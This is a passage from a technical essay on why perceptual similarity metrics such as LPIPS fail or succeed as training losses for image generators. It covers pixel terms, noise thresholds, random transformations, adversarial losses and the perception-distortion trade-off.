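Near the reference, this adds $2\mu$ to every eigenvalue of the metric's Hessian. Steep directions hardly change, but flat ones become much steeper. In the toy metric, adding $0.01(a^2+b^2)$ raises the penalty for leaving $b=5$ from 0.0025 to about 0.25. A VAE then discards $b$ only if $C$ is below about 2, instead of 200.

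Kettunen and colleagues put the smallest eigenvalue of LPIPS at about 5.5 millionths of the average one. Its condition number is 112 million, so the largest eigenvalue must be roughly 600 times the average. As a rough estimate, adding a pixel term with only 1% of the average curvature would lower the condition number to about 60,000, not far from the 25,600 they measured for E-LPIPS.

The pixel term also helps when the output is far from the reference, where LPIPS levels off. VGG's channel values are never negative, so the squared distance between two normalised feature vectors can't exceed 2 before weighting. If an output's features already share no active channels with the target's, the image can get worse with almost no increase in LPIPS. Squared pixel error keeps growing, and it quadruples when the pixel difference doubles.

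However, a pixel term also penalises differences that people don't mind, such as blades of grass in slightly different places. Where several outputs are plausible, the pixel term pulls the generator towards a blurry average of them, as in the stripes example. Its weight therefore has to be large enough to prevent gross errors but small enough that the perceptual metric still determines the texture.

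### The same generator trained with nine losses

Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, made the comparison that was missing from the VAE experiment. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model that works directly on pixels. The model learns to predict a clean photograph from a noisy copy and a caption. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and takes 50 steps, each towards a new prediction of the clean image. Each version of the model was trained for one pass over the same 100 million captioned images, and only the loss differed.

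They scored the results with a Fréchet distance, where lower is better. It uses the same formula as FID but takes features from DINOv2 instead of Inception, so its values aren't comparable with FID's. The table also gives recall, roughly the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Recall falls when a generator produces too little variety.

| Features compared | Fréchet distance, used alone | Recall, used alone | Fréchet distance, with pixel loss |
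|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 66.84 | 0.825 | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 158.45 | 0.651 | 48.65 |
| DINOv2 | 3,124.01 | 0.000 | 47.88 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3,161.15 | 0.000 | 52.55 |
| LILIE | 55.78 | 0.855 | 53.01 |

LILIE is Agarwal and colleagues' own encoder, which they designed so that it loses no information about the image.

LPIPS alone gave a Fréchet distance more than twice that of the pixel loss alone, but the two together did better than either. Chance can't explain differences of this size, since three runs with the pixel loss had a standard deviation of 1.72. The smaller gaps in the last column are less certain, because three of those four results come from single runs.

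Comparing LPIPS alone with LPIPS plus a pixel loss doesn't isolate the effect of the pixel term. The combined loss left out LPIPS at high noise levels, but LPIPS alone was applied at every level because the network would otherwise have had no training signal at high noise. Some of the damage may therefore come from using LPIPS at high noise. Training on pixels alone at high noise and LPIPS alone at low noise could separate this effect from that of omitting the pixel term. For DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, Agarwal and colleagues also changed the formula, using squared differences between features when the feature loss was used alone and the angle between feature vectors when they added the pixel loss.

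DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 failed far more badly than LPIPS. SigLIP 2 describes an image with 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, as many as a 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains, so a shortage of features isn't the reason. The features could preserve everything in the image, but the network's training doesn't require them to. LPIPS may have done less damage because it includes early VGG layers, which stay closer to the pixels.

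Repeated sampling probably worsens errors that the loss doesn't penalise, because every pixel of the predicted image affects the input to the next step. If the features are right but the pixels are wrong, the network soon receives inputs unlike its training data. The evaluation can't explain the failure of DINOv2 as a loss, because it also used DINOv2 features and should, if anything, have favoured that loss.

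Features that were useless on their own still helped when added to the pixel loss, lowering the distance by 14 to 19 points. Much of this benefit seems to come from faster learning. After two passes through the data, the pixel loss alone reached 49.20, about what pixels plus LPIPS had reached after one. The combination reached 39.35 after two passes, so its lead shrank from 18 points to 10.

These results support the claim that LPIPS needs a pixel term, but they don't show that adding one would have fixed the VAEs' digits. With squared error, a diffusion model learns to predict the average of all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one, and the sampling procedure relies on this average. A VAE's decoder outputs the finished picture, where an average looks blurred. Agarwal and colleagues also tested only one family of generators at one resolution, and used automatic scores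 rather than human viewers.

### An invertible encoder that works alone

LILIE is the exception in the table because it beat the pixel loss without being combined with it. It turns an image into an equally large grid of features through exactly reversible steps. Different images therefore never have the same features, which makes the distance injective.

To train the encoder, Agarwal and colleagues add random noise to its output and have a small vision-language model write the image's caption from the result. The encoder learns to make whatever matters for the caption large enough to be detected despite the noise. They discard the language model, freeze the encoder and use the squared difference between its features as the loss. Close to a clean image, the encoder magnifies the remaining errors about fivefold compared with pixels, which gives the generator a stronger signal about them.

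Two further tests, with a smaller generator of 700 million parameters, show that an invertible encoder isn't enough to give a usable loss. The first used an encoder trained without noise. Its loss gave a Fréchet distance of 1,502 when used alone and between 1,833 and 2,165 when combined with the pixel loss, compared with 115 for the pixel loss alone after the same amount of training. Adding a pixel loss therefore doesn't make every learned distance usable. One possible reason is that the pixel loss adds slope in directions where the learned distance is flat but doesn't reduce the slope in directions where it is far too steep, and an encoder trained without noise may have had many such steep directions.

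The second test kept the noise but replaced the captions with random words. Combined with the pixel loss, this encoder gave 82.06, no better than the 80.24 for pixels alone, while the encoder trained with real captions gave 65.86. The improvement therefore depends on what the encoder learned from the captions.

Another possible reason LILIE did better than LPIPS as a sole loss is that its loss put more emphasis on nearly clean images. Agarwal and colleagues multiply both the pixel loss and the LILIE loss by a factor that rises from 1 at the highest noise to 400 at the lowest. Their formulas for LPIPS, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 don't include this factor.

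### Small weights and a noise threshold

Agarwal and colleagues followed the recipe in *PixelGen* (Ma, Xu and Zhang, 2026) for their combined losses. *PixelGen* trains a pixel-based diffusion model with LPIPS for local texture and a DINOv2 distance for the overall content of the scene. On ImageNet, LPIPS lowered FID from 23.67 to 10.00, and adding the DINOv2 distance lowered it to 7.46. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) reports a similar gain for a single-step generator. LPIPS lowered its FID from 9.56 to 5.62, and adding features from ConvNeXt-V2, a newer recognition network, lowered it to 3.53.

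FID may exaggerate these gains because Inception and VGG were both trained on ImageNet. But Agarwal and colleagues also found a clear benefit from LPIPS when measuring with DINOv2 features, so the shared training data probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Both systems give the perceptual losses small weights and switch them off when the input is very noisy. So does *SeeClear* (2026), a method for estimating the depth of transparent objects.

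| System | Weights of the perceptual losses | Noise levels at which they are active |
|---|---|---|
| PixelGen, as set up by Agarwal and colleagues | LPIPS 0.1, DINOv2 0.01 | All but the noisiest 30% of the scale |
| Pixel MeanFlow | LPIPS 0.4, ConvNeXt-V2 0.1 | All but the noisiest 20% (40% in long runs) |
| SeeClear | LPIPS 0.05 | The least noisy 30% |

The weights aren't directly comparable, since the main losses have different scales. A threshold can also affect more training examples than its value suggests. Agarwal and colleagues draw noisy examples more often than nearly clean ones, so about 48% of their training examples, rather than 30%, have no perceptual loss.

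The threshold is needed because a noisy input leaves much of the image undecided. *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) reports that a model can reliably infer only coarse structure under heavy noise, and that fine details become recoverable as the noise decreases. Under heavy noise, the right prediction under squared error is therefore a blurry average. LPIPS penalises blur, so it pushes the network to predict one sharp image too early. If the network keeps predicting the most typical image, its outputs become less varied. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that perceptual losses at high noise reduced recall. Switching them off there improved recall and left FID almost unchanged. Even so, recall in their main comparison was 0.60, slightly below the 0.63 of the model without perceptual losses.

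A perceptual loss with a constant weight also has its greatest influence at high noise. Wang, Venkatachalapathy and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution*, show this for networks that predict the noise $\epsilon$ instead of the image. If $z$ is the noisy input and $\gamma$ the share of its variance that comes from the image, the predicted image is

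$$\hat{x}=\frac{z-\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\gamma}} .$$

The chain rule multiplies the gradient of the perceptual loss by $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$, ignoring the sign, when it is passed back to the network's output. This factor is about 0.1 when $\gamma=0.99$ and about 10 when $\gamma=0.01$. PixelGen predicts the image directly, so the factor doesn't arise, but its main loss has a smaller weight at high noise, so the perceptual loss also has relatively more influence there.

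Wang and colleagues added a VGG feature loss, without a threshold, to a diffusion model that enlarges small images, and tested it mainly on brain scans. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary model's output was full of noise, while the version with the VGG loss showed clear anatomy. After a million steps, the two had nearly the same scores. For fourfold enlargement, SSIM was 0.8406 without the VGG loss and 0.8436 with it. The small input image determines much of the output, which may make high noise less of a problem than it is for a generator that starts from a caption.

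The company Photoroom also adds LPIPS and DINOv2 losses to the pixel loss of its open image generator, *PRX Pixel*. It is less clear whether these losses make pixel-based generators better than those that work on compressed images. Ma and colleagues report an FID of 5.11 after 80 passes through ImageNet, better than a strong compressed-image model trained for 800. *DiffusionBench* (2026) retrained PixelGen and two other pixel-based models with shared code and found that their FID after 80 passes was typically worse than that of compressed-image models. This casts doubt on the ranking of the two approaches, but it doesn't test what the perceptual losses contribute.

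### How E-LPIPS closes blind spots

Kettunen and colleagues changed the metric itself instead of adding a separate loss. E-LPIPS differs from LPIPS with VGG in four ways:

- It applies the same random transformation to both images before comparing them. The transformation can shift, flip or rotate the images, swap their colour channels, darken each channel by a different amount and shrink the images by a factor of up to eight.
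- It compares all the convolutional layers and the input image, where LPIPS uses only the last layer at each resolution. The input layer amounts to a built-in pixel term with a fitted weight.
- It switches off a random 1% of the network's values each time, a technique called dropout.
- It replaces max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small block, so the other values can change freely without affecting later layers.

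The distance is the average over all these random choices. Pixel changes that leave the features unchanged at one position and size will usually alter them at another, so it's much harder to find a change that leaves the features unchanged every time. Training generally needs only one random transformation per step, and computing the metric with its gradient takes about 20% longer than for LPIPS.

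Kettunen and colleagues added the changes one after another to see which mattered, and repeated their search for visible image differences that the metric misses. The table shows how far the search could move the pixels, on a scale where a slightly noisy copy is 1.

| Version of the metric | Distance reached |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| All layers and average pooling added | 14.5 |
| Shifts, rotations and flips added | 10.8 |
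| Colour changes added | 6.3 |
| Several image sizes added | 4.6 |
| Dropout added (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

Every step helped, and the colour changes helped most, though the size of each gain may depend on the order of the steps. The built-in pixel term did little by itself. Its weight came from fitting to BAPPS, which rewards correct rankings and gives no particular reason to penalise strange images outside the dataset.

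None of this showed up in the agreement score, and restoration networks trained on E-LPIPS improved only slightly. Those networks may have had little opportunity to exploit the blind spots, because their damaged input already determined most of the output.

### Random transformations in latent space

Random transformations made a much bigger difference when researchers adapted LPIPS to latent space, the compressed representation that many diffusion models use in place of pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, represents a 512 by 512 pixel image as four channels of 64 by 64 numbers. Ordinary LPIPS is slow to use with such models because these numbers must be decoded into an image at every training step.

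*Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided decoding the compressed images by training a version of VGG to recognise objects in them directly, then fitting calibration weights to BAPPS as usual. The new metric matched human judgements about as well as the original, but as a training loss it produced wavy, patchy artefacts. It failed even at the simplest recovery task, adjusting a single random starting point until it matches a single target.

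Kang and colleagues then borrowed the idea behind E-LPIPS, applying the same random changes to both compressed images at each step, including geometric transformations and blanking out part of the image. The search then recovered the target almost perfectly. The features and calibration weights came from the same procedure as before, so this is unusually clear evidence that a metric can predict human choices well, fail as a loss, and become usable without new human judgements. The regularised metric also worked without a pixel term.

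They used the metric to train a generator that produces in one step what the original model produces in many. Training with it gave a lower FID than training with squared error, the Pseudo-Huber loss or ordinary LPIPS. It also cut the time to compute the loss from 117 to 12 milliseconds and the extra memory from 15 to 0.6 gigabytes. The final system adds an adversarial loss to improve quality further. Training the one-step generator is easier for a similarity metric than ordinary diffusion training, because each noise input has exactly one correct image, the one the original model makes from it.

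*TLCM* (2024) also trains a latent version of LPIPS for fast generation, with the same changes to VGG. Pixel MeanFlow uses a milder form of the same idea, applying a random crop and resize before its perceptual losses.

### Adversarially trained backbones

Another approach is to train the backbone itself adversarially, so that its output changes little when an image is altered in tiny ways that people can't see. One might expect such a network to match human similarity judgements more closely.

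Uelwer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Robust Perceptual Losses for Image Reconstruction* by training super-resolution networks with perceptual losses built on such backbones. These networks tended to produce more artefacts than networks whose losses used ordinary backbones. The researchers found no automatic measure that reliably captured the difference, so the finding rests on looking at the images.

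Adversarial training may correct the less harmful kind of error. It makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so the metric overrates invisible changes less often, but it may also underrate visible ones more often, which a generator can exploit. Feather and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks respond more to smooth changes in colour and shading, while ordinary networks respond more to noise-like patterns, which is consistent with this. This explanation is only a possibility, since nobody measured the two effects in the super-resolution networks.

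Robust backbones have since done well at predicting human choices. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes fitting LPIPS weights to BAPPS while altering one of the distorted images to mislead the metric. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that robust versions of CLIP and DINO predict two-alternative judgements better than the originals and also resist attacks. After further fitting to such judgements, robust CLIP was competitive with DreamSim. These properties are useful for searching and filtering images, the uses given in the paper. They don't overturn the 2022 result, because that experiment tested the metric as a training loss.

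### New judgements on the images that training produces

All of these remedies leave the human data unchanged. One could instead collect judgements on the kinds of image where the metric goes wrong. This would mean training a generator on the metric, showing people its outputs next to other versions of the same images, adding their answers to the data, refitting the metric and training the generator again.

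At the BAPPS judges' rate of about three seconds per answer, collecting five answers for each of 10,000 new triplets would take about 42 hours of judging. Ding and colleagues' comparisons of restored photographs already provide some suitable data.

*Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020) applies a related idea to models that score an image without a reference. It selects pairs of images that the model scores equally but an established metric scores very differently, or the reverse. People then rate these images, and the model learns from their ratings. This concentrates human effort on likely mistakes, as in Wang and Simoncelli's competition between metrics. But the pairs come from an existing set of distorted images, so the method can miss artefacts that appear only when a generator minimises the model's score.

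*Training a Task-Specific Image Reconstruction Loss* (Mustafa et al., 2022) targets such artefacts without using human judgements. Its loss consists of several small networks that learn to detect the flaws typical of a particular restoration method. Training them requires only a single photograph and distorted versions of it, and the resulting loss outperformed established ones for super-resolution, denoising and JPEG artefact removal. Mustafa and colleagues conclude that a good loss doesn't have to predict perceived quality well, as long as it detects the distortions that the method tends to produce.

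New human judgements could show which of those distortions matter most to viewers. But calibration weights can't make a frozen backbone respond to an artefact that doesn't affect its features, so refitting might require changing the backbone or giving more weight to the pixels. The next generator may also exploit different flaws in the metric, so researchers would have to keep collecting judgements until new rounds revealed no visible damage that the metric misses.

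## Whether a perfect similarity metric would be a good training loss

Even if repeated rounds of new human judgements produced a metric that exactly matched the difference people see between any two images, a generator trained on it could still produce poor images, because part of the problem may come from what training minimises.

A generator rarely has enough information to determine the image. A VAE's code leaves out detail, and many originals could have produced the same blurred photograph. Let $y$ be what the generator receives and $x$ the true image. Training compares each output with the one original that happened to go with $y$, so over many examples it minimises the average distance

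$$F(\hat{x})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(x,\hat{x})\mid y\bigr] .$$

The best output is the image with the smallest average distance to all the originals that $y$ allows. This image is a compromise between them, and the formula has no term for whether it looks real. Adding random numbers to the generator's input, so that it could produce a different possible original each time, doesn't help, because the average of $F$ over several outputs can't be lower than the minimum of $F$. Training therefore still favours the best compromise every time.

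### An edge with two possible positions

Suppose the boundary between a black area and a white one is equally likely to be at column 0 or column 4, and the input doesn't determine which. The table gives the average distance for one row of pixels under squared error and two invented metrics. The shift-tolerant metric assigns a sharp edge a distance equal to the square of its displacement, and a grey strip a distance of 10. The limited version counts any displacement of two columns or more as a distance of 4.

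| Output | Squared pixel error | Shift-tolerant metric | Limited shift tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge at column 0 | 130,050 | 8 | 2 |
| Sharp edge at column 2 | 130,050 | 4 | 4 |
| Grey strip from column 0 to column 4 | 65,025 | 10 | 10 |

Squared error leads to the grey strip, which looks blurred. The shift-tolerant metric leads to a sharp edge halfway between columns 0 and 4. That edge looks fine on its own, but if the picture shows tiles whose edges always fall on multiples of four, no real image has an edge there. A metric with limited tolerance leads to a possible image, but the generator can produce the same one every time. If column 0 were slightly more likely, for example, the edge would never appear at column 4.

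A better metric can therefore remove the blur without giving the right variety of images.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this. In their setting, an algorithm sees only a degraded image $Y$ and produces an estimate $\hat{X}$ of the original $X$. Distortion is the average of some measure $\Delta(X,\hat{X})$, which is never negative and is zero for identical images. Perceptual quality is the gap $d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})$ between the distribution of natural images and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs. The best quality possible at distortion $D$ is

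$$P(D)=\min\bigl\{\,d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})\;:\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]\le D\,\bigr\} ,$$

where the minimum covers every algorithm that sees only $Y$.

The smallest possible gap never grows as the permitted distortion grows, and the curve is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument. The result covers every distortion measure, including distances between VGG features. It is weak by itself, because loosening a limit can't make the best outcome worse, and the curve could be flat, which would mean there is no conflict between low distortion and a small gap.

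Two further theorems show that minimising distortion can conflict with producing realistic images. The first applies when the degraded image doesn't determine the original and only one estimator minimises the distortion. Even if that estimator reproduces the distribution of natural images in one setting, some arbitrarily small change to the setting makes it fail. The second theorem shows that if several estimators tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them produces images with the wrong distribution. No metric can therefore guarantee realistic outputs across settings, but the theorems don't show that the failure must be large enough to see.

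For squared error, the cost of perfect realism has a limit. An algorithm that draws at random from the possible originals reproduces the right distribution with exactly twice the smallest possible error. The edge example shows the same factor, since a sharp edge at either position costs 130,050 and the grey strip 65,025. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) works out the full curve when the gap between distributions is a Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square change that turns one distribution into the other. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), it is

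$$D(P)=D^*+\bigl(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $D^*$ is the smallest possible error and $P^*$ the gap at that error. Combined with the factor of two, this means that closing half of the gap raises the squared error by at most 25%. Blau and Michaeli prove no such limit for learned metrics, but they found the trade-off milder for measures that capture the content of an image.

Another reply is that the theory defines quality for the outputs as a group, so a generator that always draws the same plausible edge scores badly even if each picture looks good. The theory's ideal observer also knows both distributions exactly, and someone who wants one attractive photograph may not notice what that observer would. The trade-off also disappears when the input determines the image, as it did for Kang and colleagues' one-step generator.

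The theory also suggests why agreement scores can mislead. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution algorithms and found that distortion measures could track quality well among algorithms far from the limit, but that close to it, lower distortion went with worse-looking images. A metric can therefore score well on a test set full of crude distortions and still rank the best generators wrongly.

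### Why engineers add an adversarial loss

If the problem is that training compares each output with a single target, a natural remedy is to compare the outputs as a group with real images. An adversarial loss does this, because the second network's success at telling the two groups apart grows with the gap between their distributions. The combined loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x,\hat{x})]+\lambda\,d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}}) .$$

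The weight $\lambda$ selects a point on the trade-off curve. Blau and Michaeli tested this by removing heavy noise from images of handwritten digits, with squared error as the distortion. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, the digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate. At one setting, the error equalled that of an estimator that always picks the most probable original, but the perceptual quality was far better. That estimator never blurs, but under heavy noise it returned mostly blank images because the dataset contained many identical blanks.

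Recent systems also use different losses for different purposes. *LPNSR* (2026), a diffusion method for enlarging images, reports that squared error alone gave the best pixel accuracy and the weakest perceptual quality. Adding LPIPS markedly improved perceptual quality but slightly reduced accuracy. Adding an adversarial loss raised realism scores further but made the outputs less faithful to the originals.

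Adversarial training can also restore detail that is missing after training with perceptual losses. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) reports that it corrected a lack of fine detail in pixel-based generators, including PixelGen, which had already been trained with LPIPS and DINOv2. In two generators that work on compressed images, the share of fine detail barely changed. Ma and colleagues had left adversarial losses out of PixelGen because these losses are often unstable.

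### Compromises between noisy and shifted copies

Kettunen and colleagues computed such compromises for real metrics, rather than the invented ones in the edge example. They looked for the image closest to ten noisy or shifted copies of a photograph, which they call the barycentre of the copies. With E-LPIPS, the barycentre still looked much like the copies, a property they call perceptual convexity. With pixel distance, the barycentre of the noisy copies lost the noise, and that of the shifted copies was blurred.

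Ordinary LPIPS gave the worst compromise of the three, even though it agrees with human judgements about as well as E-LPIPS does. Kettunen and colleagues connect this with its blind spots. When a metric is insensitive to many changes, the image closest to all ten copies can contain things that none of them contains. Averaging and blind spots can therefore combine to produce strange images that are not necessarily blurred.

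They also computed sequences of eight images between two neighbouring video frames, keeping each step as small as possible under a given metric. Pixel distance produced a cross-fade. Under E-LPIPS, many features moved or rotated from one position to the other, much as the edge ends up halfway under the shift-tolerant metric. LPIPS produced this motion less well.

These tests cover only small differences, so they don't show what a compromise between a 4 and a 9 would look like, and perhaps no good one exists. The search also squared each distance. LPIPS is already a sum of squares, so squaring it again gave copies far from the compromise more weight than they would have in ordinary training, which averages LPIPS itself.

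### Why diffusion training needs the average

In a diffusion model, the blurry compromise between the possible originals is only an intermediate prediction. It does no harm because each small step towards it makes some originals more likely than others, so later predictions become sharper.

For this to produce images in the right proportions, the prediction has to be the exact average of the possible originals. Squared error has this average as its target. For a noisy image $z$,

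$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}(z)-x\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl\lVert\hat{x}(z)-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\bigr\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl\lVert\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]-x\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

and the last term doesn't depend on the model. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) uses the same identity for models that predict the direction of the step.

A one-pixel example shows how changing the distance can affect a generator's output. The pixel $x$ should be white (+1) 60% of the time and black (−1) 40% of the time. Its noisy value is $z=tx+(1-t)\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean pixel). If the model is perfectly trained with squared error and the sampler takes very small steps, it produces black the correct 40% of the time.

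With absolute error, the best prediction is the more likely value instead of the average. At the start, white is more likely whatever the noise, so every path first moves toward white. Only paths that start below about −0.90 turn back and end at black, and about 18% of starting points drawn from the bell curve are that low. The sampler therefore produces black 18% of the time instead of 40%, although every pixel is a valid black or white.

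The distances that keep the average as the target form a known family, the Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a strictly convex function $\varphi$:

$$D_\varphi(u,v)=\varphi(u)-\varphi(v)-\langle\nabla\varphi(v),\,u-v\rangle .$$

Squared error is the case $\varphi(v)=\lVert v\rVert^2$. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) shows that every member of the family works, and *Generator Matching* (2024) shows that no other distance does. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, state both results for smooth distances that are zero only when their two inputs are equal. A loss can weight some directions of error more than others if the weights are fixed. But in a loss on VGG features the weights change with the image, as Wang and colleagues describe for diffusion-based super-resolution, so such a loss generally has a different target.

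### The invertible encoder as a test

Invertible features don't solve this problem. Agarwal and colleagues explain the success of LILIE, their invertible encoder, by noting that an output that matches the target's features exactly must also match its pixels. But when several originals are possible, no output can match them all. If $f$ is the encoder, the best prediction is

$$\hat{x}=f^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z]\bigr) ,$$

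which usually differs from the average image. For the pixel that is white 60% of the time, the average is 0.2. With the invertible function $f(x)=x^3$, the average of the cubes is also 0.2, so the prediction is its cube root, about 0.58.

A generator trained on LILIE alone beat one trained on the pixel loss without losing variety, so a wrong target does not necessarily make a generator fail. The results show at most a faint sign of the changed target. Going from 50 to 75 sampling steps slightly worsened the Fréchet distance for LILIE alone, from 55.78 to 56.63, and slightly improved it for the other two losses tested. Adding a pixel term did not always help. With an encoder trained on twice as much noise, it raised the distance from about 97 to about 124.

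One possible reason is that the average is often close to a single image. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, studied noisy versions of ImageNet photographs in a compressed image space. At all but the highest fifth of noise levels, a noisy training image was almost always much closer to its own original than to any other. The average of the possible originals is then nearly that one photograph, so any distance that is zero only for the right image has nearly the same target.

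PixelGen and Pixel MeanFlow switch off their perceptual losses in roughly the noisiest 20% to 30% of the scale, close to the range where the target would change most. The match is only approximate, because both systems work on pixels. Since the target would change less at lower noise, a changed average is unlikely to explain what LPIPS does there. Blind spots are still a plausible cause, because many images can be close to a single target under LPIPS.

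At lower noise, the loss can still affect how the model generalises. Song and colleagues found that the sampler soon reaches noisy images unlike those seen in training, where the model has to generalise. Lin and Yang (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss*, argue that squared error makes models generalise badly by blending pixels from different training images, so that a face might have four eyes. They consider the choice of loss open because perfect training would only reproduce the training set.

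Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with squared error, then continued training with a loss that measured the distance between features from a frozen copy of the model. With 50 sampling steps and no guidance (a common way to strengthen the caption's influence), FID fell from 29.63 to 24.42. The same starting noise still gave similar content and layout, as expected if the target had changed little. Guidance combined with a rescaling step gave a better FID of 18.67.

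### Smooth faces and grid patterns

The two explanations predict different flaws in the 2020 VAEs' images. Averaging should cause blur or missing detail, mostly where the latent code leaves positions uncertain, whereas blind spots in the metric should cause structured patterns that it barely penalises, even where the code determines the image.

The faces generated with SSIM fit the averaging account well. Czolbe and colleagues report that the eyes and mouths were realistic, but hair, glasses and backgrounds were blurred or missing. Eyes and mouths sit in nearly the same place in every photograph. Watson-DFT tolerates small shifts, and its faces had clear haircuts and some visible strands of hair but lacked skin imperfections. This resembles a compromise that stays sharp but loses details that vary unpredictably between faces. The choice of Kullback-Leibler weight may also have contributed.

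LPIPS-VGG, by contrast, reproduced strands of hair, skin imperfections and reflections accurately, but added grid-like patterns. A plain average of face photographs would have less fine detail and no grid, so the metric's blind spots are a more likely cause than averaging. Those blind spots may still have caused the grid by letting a bad compromise between several targets score well, as in the LPIPS barycentres. Kang and colleagues' recovery test shows that such damage can occur without uncertainty about the target, because their unregularised metric failed with a single known target.

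The digit results are stronger evidence against averaging as the main cause. The digit VAE had a code of only two numbers, compared with 256 for the faces, so its decoder had to compromise a great deal. Yet the versions trained with Watson-DFT, SSIM and Adaptive-Loss all produced recognisable digits from a two-number code, and only the LPIPS versions failed.

Lengthening the code and reducing the Kullback-Leibler weight in steps could test these explanations. Smoothness caused by averaging should fade as the decoder receives more information, but patterns caused by the metric's blind spots should remain.
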